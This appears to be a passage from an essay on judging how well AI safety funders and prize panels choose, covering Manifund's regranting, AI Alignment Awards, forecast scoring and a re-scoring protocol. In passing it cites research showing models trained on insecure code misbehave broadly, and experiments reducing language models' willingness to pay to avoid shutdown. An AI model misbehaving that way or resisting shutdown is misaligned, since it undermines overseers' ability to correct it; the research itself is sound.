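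Manifund has looked back at its regranting programme, which gives experts budgets to spend on AI safety projects of their choice. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* discusses three successes in detail, and its criticisms are mild. Neel Nanda, who helped fund a survey of the field, was less sure than Richardson that it was a particularly good grant, and a glossy version of the survey for policymakers never appeared. Richardson had recently joined Manifund's staff and called the judgements low-confidence.

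Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* appeals for donations and describes six of its biggest successes. The best known is Timaeus, which received $143,000 in 2023 and later merged into Resolution, the nonprofit with the $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that if its early grant had bought shares, the stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the programme's whole budget to date. But a later grant is another funder's forecast. The $7.6 million reflects Coefficient Giving's confidence in the work, and Resolution hasn't yet shown that its guarantees apply to real neural networks.

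The six hits received about $740,000 in total. Manifund lists 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million, so the appeal leaves out about 85% of the money. This may be reasonable if a few successes produce most of the value, as Manifund believes. But almost any fund with 201 projects could find six good ones. To judge whether Manifund's experts choose well, a donor needs to know how the other projects, or at least a random sample of them, turned out.

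The LessWrong Review has many more judges. Every year, forum users nominate posts that are at least a year old, review them and vote on them. Each extra vote for the same post uses up more of a voter's points than the last. The site then features about fifty of the top posts. In the first review, which covered 2018, the opening post of *Embedded Agency* did very well. The delay gives readers time to notice which ideas they still use, but most of the voters belong to the community that first admired those posts.

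### What winners' histories leave out

An award can cause the success that later seems to justify it. Jesse Hoogland, who led the Timaeus team, told Manifund that its support let the team start months earlier and let other funders see who was backing the work and why. Hoogland was fairly sure that this had helped to secure later money. That is a success for a funder that wants to help good projects grow, but it makes the later money less reliable evidence that the funder can recognise good projects, because a weaker team with the same endorsements might have raised money too.

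A prize can also reward work that needed no help. After the 2018 awards, one reader observed that the winners all seemed to have enough time or money for alignment research already. Turner replied that an earlier winning idea had been a spare-time project, done in 5 to 10 hours a week alongside coursework and research on designing molecules. Turner had first developed it for an application to a research centre, so the prize did little to bring it about. One of the organisers concluded from the discussion that the money might do more by bringing in beginners than by rewarding the best work.

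The largest gap in the evidence is about rejected entries. AI Alignment Awards named the winners and most of the honourable mentions among its 118 submissions, but published nothing about what happened to the other 106. Jan Betley, who received an honourable mention, was first author of a 2025 paper showing that training a model on insecure code made it misbehave more generally. This suggests that the judges noticed a promising researcher, but not that they undervalued the entry. There may be equally good researchers among the 106, and without checking, the organisers can't tell how many they missed.

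### Forecasts that can be scored

A funder can make later checks much more informative by asking judges for forecasts when they decide. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* offers a model for wording them. In it, FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, forecast whether outsiders would take up the work of 18 AI safety projects by the end of 2028, at three donation levels each. The forecasts cost $57 in total. Two applicants, Demski and Thane Ruthenis, were past prizewinners.

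| Project | Event to check | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's work on trust | Two safety organisations adopt it | 22% | 33% |
| Ruthenis's work on models of the world | One recognised safety organisation adopts it | 21% | 34% |
| Transluce's testing tools | Two leading developers or government institutes document using them | 21% | 31% |
| Timaeus's methods | Two outside organisations use or extend them | 46% | 49% |

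The questions are strict enough for a stranger to settle, but a "no" in 2028 might mean either that Transluce's tools were useless or only that nobody mentioned them in an official document. FutureSearch thinks that many organisations already use the tools privately, and that the main obstacle is getting them to say so officially.

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, written by a FutureSearch employee, explains why the forecasts compare what happens with and without a donation. Donors presumably have some reason to expect the projects they fund to succeed, so a high success rate among funded projects doesn't show that the money helped. But each project will receive only one level of funding. If Demski gets no donation, only the 22% forecast can be tested, not the 33% one, so nobody can directly score the claim that the donation would add 11 points.

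A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. FutureSearch estimated that, without a donation, the campaign group ControlAI had a 39% chance of getting 250 members of parliament outside the US to support its statements. The forecast scores (1 − 0.39)² = 0.37 if that happens and 0.39² = 0.15 if it doesn't.

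FutureSearch also asked Anthropic's Claude Code for forecasts on three projects. Claude gave ControlAI 55%, Transluce 25% and the GPAI Policy Lab 28%, compared with FutureSearch's 39%, 21% and 11%. If none of them receives the donation, the average scores could come out like this:

| What happens by the end of 2028 | FutureSearch | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three succeeds | 0.07 | 0.15 |
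| Only ControlAI succeeds | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Only the GPAI Policy Lab succeeds | 0.33 | 0.29 |

One event can change which forecaster looks better, so three questions are far too few to choose between them. Even all 18 would give only a rough check. FutureSearch's forecasts without donations add up to about six successes, but anything from three to nine would be unsurprising even if every probability were exactly right and the projects were independent. A funder should ask each judge several questions about every finalist and combine the results over several rounds.

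The exact wording of the questions matters as much as their number. Suppose a judge in 2023 had given a 40% chance that, by the end of 2026, someone would use Thornley's method to at least halve a language model's willingness to pay for a later shutdown. The average probability of paying fell by more than half with Qwen (from 62% to 30%) but by slightly less than half with Llama (from 42% to 23%). The share of questions on which paying was the most likely choice fell by well over half with both. The judge's score would be 0.36 if the method counted as succeeding and 0.16 if it didn't, which depends on the choice of model and measure, and the question specified neither.

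### Scoring winners and rejects again

The remaining steps cost more than $57, but a prize fund could build them into its budget from the start:

1. When the judges decide, each writes down the main reason for supporting or rejecting every finalist, and says whether it concerns correctness, understanding or future usefulness.
2. Each judge also gives probabilities for three dated events per finalist: that someone finds a serious error, that an unrelated group builds on the work, and that it passes a stated test on later models.
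3. The funder keeps every winner and a random sample of rejected entries, with their authors' permission, and adds a few near misses as a separate group.
4. Two or three years later, new judges score the original texts, without names and in random order, and mark any that they recognise.
5. The new judges then receive a short file on what has happened to each entry since, and score it again.

The fourth step shows whether another panel would have made the same choices, and the fifth shows how much later evidence changes the verdict. The two scores should be kept separate because a judge who already knows that Thornley's idea led to experiments will find it hard to read the entry as Soares did in 2023. If a judge recognises an entry, that score should also be recorded separately. The file should cover rejected entries as thoroughly as winners, so someone will have to write to their authors.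 At least half of the new judges should come from outside the original panel's circle, or they may repeat its mistakes.

Suppose the funder mixes 20 winners with 20 randomly chosen rejects and compares every winner with every reject. If the original panel's choices were no better than chance by the new judges' standards, the winner should score higher in about 50% of the 400 pairs. Luck alone would produce a result of 65% or more about one time in 20. With 12 of each, roughly what AI Alignment Awards could supply, that would happen about one time in 10, and with 50 of each, about one time in 200. Most contests would need to pool several rounds to learn much about how well their panels chose.

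The new panel may also find a rejected entry that deserved to win. The funder can still pay its author, and should publish the original reason for the rejection with the award so that the next panel can watch for the same mistake.
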